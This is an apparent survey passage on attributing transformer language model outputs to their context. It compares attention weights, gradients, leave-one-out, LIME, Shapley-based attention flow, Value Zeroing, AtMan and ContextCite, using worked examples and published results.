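Without token 1, for example, the other weights become 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is 2.0, so token 1 scores 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2.

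Context length probing starts with the nearest token. If we apply it to y rather than to the KL divergence, the output is 5.0 with token 3 alone, 2.0 with tokens 2 and 3, and 0.8 with all three.

| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, aᵢ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with respect to the value, aᵢ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value times gradient, aᵢvᵢ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
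| Gradient with respect to eᵢ, aᵢ(vᵢ − y) | −0.48 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Leave-one-out, aᵢ(vᵢ − y)/(1 − aᵢ) | −1.2 | 0.086 | 0.467 |
| Context length probing | −1.2 | −3.0 | – |

All of these scores are correct, and they differ because they measure different things. Token 1 has the largest weight and adds nothing to the sum, but removing it changes the output more than removing either of the other tokens. It behaves like an attention sink. It has 60% of the weight, so removing it makes the other two weights 2.5 times as large.

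Token 2 gets opposite signs from the two perturbation methods. Leave-one-out compares the full context with tokens 1 and 3. Those two tokens give an output of 0.714, slightly below the full-context output, so token 2 raises the output slightly. Length probing compares tokens 2 and 3 with token 3 alone. Adding token 2 takes three quarters of the weight from token 3, which has a value of 5, and lowers the output by 3.

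Within one head, the leave-one-out score is the gradient with respect to eᵢ divided by 1 − aᵢ, so the two always have the same sign. They differ by about 1% for a token with a weight of 0.01, but for token 1 the leave-one-out score is 2.5 times the gradient. The gradient is therefore a good approximation of the leave-one-out score when the head spreads its attention over many tokens and a poor one when a single token dominates.

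In a full model, the same calculation for any head leads to the formula that Edin and colleagues used to explain attention self-repair. The removal formula is harder to extend to a full model because deleting a token also changes the vectors at later positions, and therefore the queries, keys and values in every later layer.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the same kind of relationship for a trained model. Their classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. It has one layer with several heads, and a linear layer turns the heads' output at a special classification token into a single number. For one head, the gradient with respect to the embedding of token t is

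αₜWᵥᵀwᵀ + (αₜ/√d) · w(vₜ − Σₛ αₛvₛ) · Wₖᵀq,

where Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys, w is the final linear layer, q is the query and d is the number of entries in a key. With several heads, the gradient is the average of these expressions.

The first term is the token's influence through its value, and the second is its influence through its attention weight. For the head in the worked example, suppose moving a token's embedding by one unit raises both its vᵢ and its eᵢ by one. The full gradient is then aᵢ + aᵢ(vᵢ − y), or (0.12, 0.36, 0.52), which ranks the tokens in the opposite order from the attention weights.

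Both terms contain αₜ, which helps explain why attention weights and gradients often correlate in shallow models. But the gradient also includes the final layer, which can turn a large attention weight into evidence against the predicted label or cancel it. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold in deeper models.

They also derived an approximation for LIME, which here replaces random words with an "unknown" token and fits a linear formula to the results. For one head, the score of a word is roughly proportional to

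w(αₜvₜ − αᵤvᵤ),

where αᵤ and vᵤ are the weight and value that the unknown token would have in the same position. A word therefore scores close to zero if it contributes about as much as its replacement, so the choice of replacement matters. The proof requires a long text in which every word is different, and an input window much longer than the text.

This approximation leaves out the redistribution of weight that gave token 1 its score of −1.2. This can matter in long texts too. If every value were 5, including the unknown token's, the output would be 5 whichever words LIME replaced, so all the scores should be 0, but the formula would still give a non-zero score to any word whose weight differed from the unknown token's. Lopardo and colleagues report that the formula matches LIME's actual scores well on film reviews, so it may describe their trained classifier better than it describes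 attention in general.

Depth is a bigger obstacle than the causal mask to applying these results to language models. Under a causal mask, the last position can still attend to the whole context, much as the classification token does. But the analysis leaves out feedforward blocks and residual connections, and approximation errors can build up over many layers. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a six-layer classifier, but they report the result for only one review. The correlation between LIME scores and average first-layer attention was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores.

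Lopardo and colleagues conclude in their paper that gradients and perturbation offer more useful insights than attention weights alone. They were more cautious in a January 2025 talk on the same results, concluding that the methods differ greatly and that none is clearly the one to recommend.

### The same model over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as versions of one procedure. Each method replaces the model f near an input x₀ with a simple model g, usually a linear one:

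g* = the g in 𝒢 that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ.

Here 𝒢 is the class of simple models and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. The random changes define a neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which g should imitate f. The methods that matter most here differ as follows:

| Method | How the input varies | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes to every entry | The slope |
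| Input×Gradient | The whole input shrinks very slightly | The slope |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input shrinks by any factor from 1 to 0 | The slope |
| LIME | Random inputs become zero, with more weight on small changes | The output |
| Kernel SHAP | Random inputs become zero, with Shapley weights | The output |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | One input at a time becomes zero | The output |

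In the earlier example of x² at x = 3, the gradient of 6 and the average slope of 3 are each accurate for the range they cover. Attention weights are not on the list because they are not fitted to the model's output. In the worked example of an attention head, they give an exact linear model of y, but only for changes to the values while the weights stay fixed.

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, 𝒢), the distance between the model f and the closest function in the simple class 𝒢. If the model is linear, this distance is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere. Otherwise, it makes little sense to ask for the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood.

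They illustrated this with neural networks trained on tables of health and credit data. When they tested explanations by setting inputs to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did best. When they added small random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. The ranking depended on how the test changed the input, so a test that removes text may favor removal scores over plain gradients.

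The theorem does not depend on the architecture, so it applies to deep causal models. However, it shows only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood might consist of inputs that no user cares about. Gradients could still rank the sentences of ordinary prompts in much the same order as removal does.

Han and colleagues consider methods based on continuous noise invalid for discrete inputs such as text. Gradients with respect to embeddings are still well defined, but they do not describe the effect of editing the text.

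### Weights that the output does not determine

In the example attention head, the weights (0.24, 0.75, 0.01) and (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) both produce an output of 0.8 from the same three values. Token 2 looks dominant under the first set of weights and token 1 under the second.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Suppose a head attends to n tokens and its value vectors have d entries. The output imposes at most d conditions on the weights, and the requirement that they sum to 1 adds one more. If n is greater than d + 1, the weights can therefore move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. Softmax weights are always above 0, so a small enough step keeps them positive. The head in the worked example has n = 3 and d = 1, which leaves one direction,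 (4, −5, 1). Adding 0.05 times this direction to the original weights gives (0.8, 0.05, 0.15).

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out in the output. For the worked head, effective attention is (0, 0.031, 0.154). These weights still give an output of 0.8, but they no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. For longer texts, their correlation fell as length increased towards 128 tokens. In the middle layers, the large raw weights on BERT's separator token disappeared from effective attention, which fits the earlier finding that the separator's value vectors are small in magnitude.

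Effective attention does not predict the effect of removing a token, though. Token 1 has an effective weight of 0 because its value is 0, but removing it frees 60% of the attention for the other tokens and raises the output by 1.2.

Later work questioned how much freedom the weights have. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues ignored the step in which queries and keys generate the weights. When this step is included, identifiability depends heavily on the size of the keys. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective attention need not be a probability distribution, and proposes "efficient" attention weights intended to be both identifiable and a probability distribution.

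The basic algebra applies to every layer of a causal model, with n as the number of positions visible to the head. GPT-2 Small's value vectors also have 64 entries, so its heads meet the condition from the 66th position onwards, which most long prompts reach. The attention map itself is still unambiguous, because the model computed one particular set of weights, and anyone with access to the model can read them. The weights show where the head read from, but they do not show that the output depended on that exact distribution.

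### Attention flow and Shapley values

Shapley values are attractive because they are the only way to divide a payoff that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, a participant who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two who always have the same effect get equal shares. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention weights, rollout and leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values, except in degenerate cases. They also argued that attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities, could be a Shapley value if the participants were all tokens in one layer and the payoff was the total flow.

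The claim about leave-one-out is too broad. Leave-one-out scores differ from Shapley values only when sources interact, so the two are equal in the earlier case of two sentences that each add half of the score.

The proof of the positive result also has a gap, because it requires that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others in its layer unchanged. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Two tokens can each send a flow of 0.5 to a third position, but only 0.5 can leave that position. Either token alone can supply the full 0.5, so adding the other does not increase the total. Fair shares would be 0.25 each, but an algorithm that finds one maximum flow might assign 0.5 to one token and 0 to the other.

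In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found that such ties are common in practice, so the scores can depend on which maximum flow the algorithm finds. They add a penalty that leaves exactly one solution. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token. Both methods define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. This makes the Shapley property trivial, as Metzger and colleagues acknowledge, because any list of numbers consists of Shapley values if a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers.

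The worked head shows that the Shapley values of the flow imply little about the output y. With a single layer, the maximum flow from each token is its attention weight, so attention flow gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which are the Shapley values of the flow. If the head outputs 0 when it sees no tokens, the Shapley values of y are about (−1.23, −0.08, 2.11).

Metzger and colleagues extend attention flow to causal models, with a correction for the number of paths available at each position. The method's guarantee still covers only the flow of attention, not the value vectors or feedforward blocks.

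Results on classifiers also suggest that the Shapley guarantee matters less than what the capacities measure. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared raw attention with two versions of attention flow that satisfy the same Shapley conditions. When they masked the highest-scoring tokens in IMDB film reviews, the predicted label's probability fell by an average of 0.329 for raw attention, 0.313 for standard attention flow and 0.498 for the version whose capacities combine attention weights with their gradients.

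### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients share a different limitation, which *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves for all complete and linear methods. Completeness fixes the total of the scores, as in Integrated Gradients. A method is linear in the paper's sense if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

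For a model f with one input, x = 3, and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score to be f(3) − f(0). The function f(x) = x gets a score of 3. So does a function that rises as 2x until x = 2 and then falls as 6 − x, because it also equals 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 3. Near x = 3, the first function is rising and the second is falling, so the score alone doesn't determine whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

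Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction. For any two behaviours near the input that a user wants to tell apart, there are models that behave in these two ways and receive the same score. In the language of statistical tests, let sensitivity be the share of cases in which a test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity the share in which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. In the worst case over all such models, any test based only on the scores satisfies

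specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than random guessing. The proof requires that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region of interest, and that the class of models can represent piecewise linear functions with enough freedom. Ordinary neural networks can.

A plain gradient avoids this problem when the changes are small enough, because it depends only on how the function behaves at the input. It can fail for larger changes too, for instance because of saturation. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost every test of how the output responds to nearby changes. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to random on the images.

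For a causal language model, the theorem is most relevant to Integrated Gradients on embeddings, because embeddings are continuous. It doesn't show that the method is misleading for any particular trained model, and none of the experiments used text. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a sentence that is either present or missing has only two. In the one-input example, the score of 3 correctly gives the effect of setting x to 0, but with several sources, a source's share of the total need not equal the effect of removing it.

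Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. This can take a lot of computation if the question covers every small change. In their example of ten inputs and a model whose output changes slowly, detecting sensitivity to changes of 5% with over 90% reliability takes roughly 20,000 runs. Finding out what happens without one particular sentence takes a single extra run.

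*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a wider range of methods. If we assume little or nothing about the model, common explanations of single predictions give us no new information about it. They become informative only if the model is sufficiently simple or robust. ContextCite's check on held-out removals tests, for each answer, whether the model's response to missing sentences is close to linear, which is one such assumption.

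## Experiments that alter attention and watch the output

In the single-head example above, very different attention weights produced the same output. To test whether this also happens in trained models, researchers change the attention weights inside a model and check whether its prediction changes. If it does, an attention map describes part of the cause of the prediction. Otherwise, the map may show only a pattern that accompanies the prediction.

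### The debate of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In each model, a recurrent network processed the text in both directions, updating its state at each word. A single attention layer then combined the states into one vector for the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output.

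Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDB, the attention weights had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey or baseball, both averages were below 0.15. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than attention did with either. The recurrent network is a likely cause of the low agreement, because its state at one word also contains information about neighbouring words. When they used a network that processes each word separately, attention's correlation with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65.

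"Attention is not Explanation" tested how attention weights affect the output by shuffling each text's weights 100 times. For one negative film review, the median change in the output was only 0.006. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output almost the same, within 0.01 for classification, and found them for many texts. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", yet the prediction did not change. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. Shuffling often changed positive predictions a great deal there, probably because a few words determine the prediction.

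*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) set attention weights to zero in classifiers with five or ten possible labels and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. In models that attend to whole sentences, zeroing the highest weight left the decision unchanged in roughly 86 to 91% of texts, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. It still changed the decision more often than zeroing a random weight did. The paper also tested removing items one after another until the decision changed. Removing them in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually took fewer removals than going in order of the weights themselves.

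An unchanged decision does not prove that the sentence was irrelevant. Several sentences can each reveal that a question is about sports, so the model can lose one of them without changing its label. Leave-one-out can underrate repeated facts for the same reason.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had edited the weights separately for each text, after disconnecting them from the layers that compute them. No trained model had produced those weights, so they did not describe another way for a model to reach its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that an average IMDB review has 179 tokens and a binary classifier reduces their weights to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result.

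They therefore trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently. Its training minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention,

where λ sets how strongly the training favours different attention. On IMDB, the two models' attention differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69, while their predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. Trained models can thus reach similar predictions with different attention, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that this was harder than editing the weights text by text.

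Another test used the weights in a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
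| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than equal weights on all four tasks, and the alternative weights did much worse than the original ones on three of them. This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary. It shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task, but not that the original model relied on them.

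Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the full model to weight every position equally, its F1 score on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Altering the weights of such a model reveals little about attention on tasks that need it.

Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one, and that a plausible account may be enough for some purposes. They agreed that the alternative weights gave anyone who wants a single faithful account a reason for caution.

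Later results suggest that these findings depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two input texts but not on tasks with one. Answering a question about a passage involves two texts and resembles what a chatbot does with its context. However, the evidence on such tasks is mixed, since Jain and Wallace found an average τ of only 0.20 between attention and gradients when their model answered questions about CNN articles.

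Most of these experiments used recurrent classifiers with one attention layer and a few possible labels. A causal language model has many layers of heads, and changing a weight in one layer also changes the queries, keys and values in later layers. It chooses its output from tens of thousands of tokens. Serrano and Smith noted that almost anything might change the top choice in such a task, so their test would need a different threshold. The 2019 results show that a high weight can have little effect, but not how often this happens in a language model.

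### Shifting attention in causal language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, altered attention in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context through a text. If the attention that these function tokens receive is what matters, giving them more should help. They added a constant δ to each function token's score before softmax, in every layer and head:

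new score = q·kⱼ/√d + δ.

The largest setting, δ = 2, multiplies the token's exponential by e², or about 7.4, before softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. The average weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, but absolute increases of only 0.0018 and 0.0027 out of a total weight of 1.

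GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model did not improve significantly. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but Dangal and Shakya ran that test with only two random seeds. OPT improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, with a net effect near zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

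The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. The paper reports the outcome as a change in "degradation", which it defines elsewhere as the decline of attention with distance. It gives no separate definition for this test, so the figures may not measure the model's predictions at all. It also verifies the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

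Even with a clear outcome measure, the design would not show whether the tokens with high weights in an attention map mattered for a particular prediction, which is what readers of these maps usually want to know. It raises attention to certain parts of speech in all heads at once, including heads that may work against the correct prediction.

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention declines faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. They placed four facts about people with invented names in a text and counted how often the model ranked the correct name above the three others. At a distance of 80 tokens, the results were as follows:

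| Model | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Correct name ranked first of the four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Between LLaMA and OPT, the model with the steeper decline in attention did worse, as one would expect if attention mattered, yet they describe this difference as the opposite of what the decline would predict. The three models also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether attention matters. A better argument for their view is that both larger models retrieved more names as the distance grew, although average attention fell. But the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, which could also have affected the results.

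### Removing whole heads

Researchers can also remove an attention head by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review such experiments in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They report that in 2019 work by Michel and colleagues, the heads with the highest average weights were not always the ones whose removal did the most harm.

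One likely reason for this is that some heads attend mostly to an attention sink. Other heads have clear effects in causal models. According to the review, removing induction heads damages a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt but leaves its other abilities intact.

A small effect from removing a head doesn't prove that the head was unused. Another head may perform the same function, and Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads that take over only when others are missing. Large effects can also mislead, because removing a head may give later layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

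The review is a useful guide to this literature, but some of its details are unreliable. For example, it credits Serrano and Smith with reporting correlations across BERT's heads, although they did not test BERT. Removing a head measures the importance of everything the head does, rather than the importance of the tokens it highlights in one prompt.

### Value Zeroing

Interventions can produce scores for individual tokens as well. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced Value Zeroing, which measures how much one token contributes to the vector at another position. For a given layer, it works like this:

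1. It computes the layer's normal output vector at position i.
2. It sets the value vector of token j to zero in all the layer's heads, leaving the queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
3. It computes the output at position i again and measures the cosine distance between the two vectors, which is 0 if they point in the same direction.

The score includes the feedforward block and the other steps inside the layer, which raw attention weights leave out.

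Zeroing a token's value has a different effect from zeroing its attention weight. In the earlier single-head example, zeroing a token's weight and rescaling the others gives its leave-one-out score, whereas zeroing its value lowers the output by its value-times-gradient score. Token 1, which has a value of 0 but receives 60% of the attention, has a leave-one-out score of −1.2 and a value-times-gradient score of 0. Mohebbi and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed because deleting a token from the input would change the attention pattern they wanted to describe.

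Mohebbi and colleagues compared several methods on BERT, using grammatical tasks such as choosing between "do" and "does". They checked each method against a reference test, in which they blanked out each word in turn and measured the fall in the probability of the correct answer. Value Zeroing had a rank correlation of 0.26 with these effects, or 0.31 after further training on the task. Input×Gradient had correlations of 0.11 and 0.16, and those for raw attention were slightly negative. Value Zeroing did best, but a correlation of about 0.3 is too low for it to replace the blanking test. To get scores for the whole model, they also had to combine the layers with rollout, which in a causal model tends to raise the first token's score.

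In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) applied Value Zeroing to GPT-2 one layer at a time. They used biographies with two to six words that reveal a person's gender, and kept those where the model correctly predicted the final pronoun. One text introduces Ron Masak as an American actor, refers to him as "He" in the next sentence and stops just before the word "his". The name, "actor" and "He" all indicate the pronoun's gender. Value Zeroing showed that GPT-2 generally relied most on the last gender cue, while BERT relied most on the first. Raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern.

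Value Zeroing shows what information enters a vector, but the model might not use that information for its prediction. Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore added a second test, value patching. They ran the model on a version of the text with all the genders reversed and saved its value vectors. Then they ran the original text, replaced one token's value vector in one layer with the saved one, and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. GPT-2's predictions also depended more on the later words, so in this task the model did use the information that entered the vector.

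The two tests agreed on a narrow grammatical choice in a small model. Value patching also needs a suitable alternative text. It can show whether "He" makes "his" more likely relative to "her", but it gives little information about words that stay the same in both versions.

### AtMan

*AtMan* connects an intervention on attention directly to the target. For each token in turn, it multiplies that token's scores before softmax by 1 − f in all layers and heads, with f normally set to 0.9. It then measures how much the target's loss increases:

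score(i) = loss with token i altered − original loss.

For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries", "burgers" received the highest score. The method needs one extra run per token but no backward pass, so it uses little more memory than an ordinary prediction.

The scores measure how much less likely the target would be if the model's heads treated a given token differently. This is close to what leave-one-out measures, but the token stays in the text, so the sentence remains intact and every other token keeps its position. The token's own vector also remains available at its position, which matters if it is the last token before the prediction.

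Multiplying a token's attention score by a factor such as 0.1 doesn't always reduce its attention weight. Suppose a head compares the token with just one other, whose score is 0. If the token's score is 4, multiplying it by 0.1 lowers its weight from 0.98 to 0.60. If its score is −4, the same multiplication raises its weight from 0.02 to 0.40. Adding the same number to every score leaves the head's original weights unchanged but can reverse the effect of the multiplication. Subtracting a positive constant from the token's score instead would always lower its weight in that head.

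*AtMan* tested its method on the causal model GPT-J with questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, measuring how well it and other methods highlighted the passage that people had marked as the answer. Altering attention had an average precision of 73.7, compared with 51.7 for Input×Gradient and 49.5 for Integrated Gradients. The best alternative, which combines attention with gradients and relevance propagation, scored only slightly lower, at 72.7. The test also assumes that the model used the marked passage, which it may not have done if it had already learned the answer in training.

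Suppressing one token at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out when the context repeats information. AtMan can address this by also suppressing tokens with similar embeddings. The AtMan paper reports that this is especially important for images, where one object often covers many patches. In text, the method might suppress both mentions of "1932", but it could easily miss a repeated date if one sentence writes it in digits and another in words.

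### Attention and wrong answers

Many papers report where attention goes without changing it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) both measures and alters attention in the same ten models, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared. The prompts had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the correct answer is always yes, even if X is false. The models often answered no when X was false, apparently because they checked the claim instead of the belief. Telling them not to check facts raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% across four common ways of stating a belief.

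Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to each false claim, averaged over all heads and layers. The share was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine, even after they accounted for the claim's length. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the share was 7.1% for wrong answers and 3.8% for correct ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was about 1.5% for both.

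Such a correlation could help predict when a model will make this mistake, and it fits the idea that the model is checking the claim. It cannot establish that the extra attention causes the mistake, because some claims may be easier to recognise as false, which could both attract attention and lead the model to answer no. An average over all heads also doesn't identify which heads are responsible.

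To test for a causal effect, Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention from the answer tokens to the claim. They subtracted a constant from the scores before softmax, choosing its size for each model on 50 separate questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%. When they asked the same model whether the claims were true, its accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not simply become more likely to say yes.

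No other model showed a clear gain. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which had the largest relative difference in attention, average accuracy on true and false claims fell from 64.7% to 64.4%. A strong correlation in one model therefore did not predict whether this intervention would work.

However, Nguyen and Salim found the correlation for attention from the last token of the prompt, while their intervention reduced attention only from the tokens generated after it. Information about the claim could already have reached the last prompt token and influenced the answer through it. The null results therefore do not rule out that the attention they measured contributed to the mistakes.

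## How well attention and gradients predict the effect of removal

Measuring the effect of removal takes many model runs. Attention maps and gradients take less computation and could replace those runs if they ranked the sources in the same order. Several research groups have tested this by computing attention and gradient scores, removing text and checking how well the scores predicted the resulting change.

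### Three measures of success

In their work on ContextCite, the method that fits a linear formula to random removals, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when one removes the k highest-scoring sources:

top-k drop = log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the top k sources).

A larger drop means the answer depended more on the sources the method picked. Leave-one-out always has the largest possible top-1 drop because it removes each source in turn and picks the one whose removal causes the largest drop. It isn't guaranteed to have the largest drop for larger k, since two sentences that repeat the same fact can each look unimportant when only one is removed.

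The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests every source's score instead of only the highest ones. A researcher removes random sets of sources and, for each set, adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The sum predicts how likely the answer still is. LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities, so it is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

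Suppose a context has three sentences. A gives the bridge's opening date, B its colour and C its engineer. Method X gives them scores of 5, 1 and 2, and method Y gives them 2, 5 and 1. Four random removals might have these results:

| Sentences kept | Actual probability of "1932" | Sum of X's scores | Sum of Y's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.85 | 7 | 3 |
| A | 0.80 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
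| B and C | 0.20 | 3 | 6 |

Method X puts only the last two rows in the wrong order, and its LDS is 0.8. Method Y has an LDS of −0.2, mainly because it predicts the highest probability for B and C, the combination whose actual probability is the lowest. If the full context gives "1932" a probability of 0.9, the top-1 drop is log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, for method X and log(0.9/0.85), or about 0.06, for method Y.

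In the table, adding B to C makes the answer less likely. Attention weights and gradient norms cannot predict this because they are never negative, so adding a sentence never lowers the summed score. This puts them at a disadvantage on LDS whenever a context contains distracting text. The missing sign matters less for the top-k drop, which depends only on which sources rank highest.

Liu and colleagues, who introduced Jacobian Scopes, used a third measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens and recorded the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct next token each time. The trapezoidal rule combines the three changes:

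AOPC = ½(0.10 − 0.05)(Δ₅ + Δ₁₀) + ½(0.20 − 0.10)(Δ₁₀ + Δ₂₀).

Changes of −1, −2 and −3 would give −0.075 − 0.25 = −0.325. A more negative value is better. All of these measures work by removing text, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) points out for the top-k drop and LDS. They can therefore show only whether a score predicts the effect of removal.

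### Averaged attention and gradient norms

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four alternatives: leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradient norm and semantic similarity. Averaged attention adds up the attention that a sentence's tokens receive, averaged over all heads and layers. The gradient method uses the gradient norm of the answer's log-probability. Semantic similarity compares the meaning of each sentence with that of the answer, without using the model that generated the answer.

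The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The benchmark used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a whole Wikipedia article (TyDi QA), questions that require combining information from several documents (HotpotQA), and summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split every answer into sentences, explained each sentence separately, and measured LDS and the top-1, top-3 and top-5 drops.

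With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives on both models, and its scores could improve further with up to 256 removals. It saves more computation over leave-one-out when the text is longer. For the Wikipedia articles, which averaged 166 sentences, 32 removals were about a fifth of what leave-one-out needs, but there was hardly any saving for the news articles, which averaged 32 sentences.

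Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Someone who had tested it only on Llama could have concluded that attention can replace removal, and would then have got misleading explanations from Phi. The Llama result is still notable because averaging treats all heads alike. The chat format helps averaging by placing a special marker before the context, so attention that goes to a sink at this first token does not count towards any sentence.

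Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested three more elaborate scores (attention rollout, Input×Gradient and the Euclidean gradient norm) in further experiments that added the model Mistral-7B and a dataset of web search questions. All three were less effective than the simpler attention and gradient scores, and ContextCite with 32 removals beat them as well. Rollout's poor result fits its known tendency to move credit to the start of the text.

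ContextCite also did best in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, which used news summaries and HotpotQA and compared it with fewer alternatives. When the sources were single words instead of sentences, it still matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. One reason is the dependence between words, and another may be that an answer draws on many separate words.

LDS favors ContextCite because it tests each method on random removals of about half the sources, the same kind of removals ContextCite uses to fit its scores. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing one source from the full context. The top-k drop is a fairer comparison because it removes a few chosen sources, and ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on that measure too.

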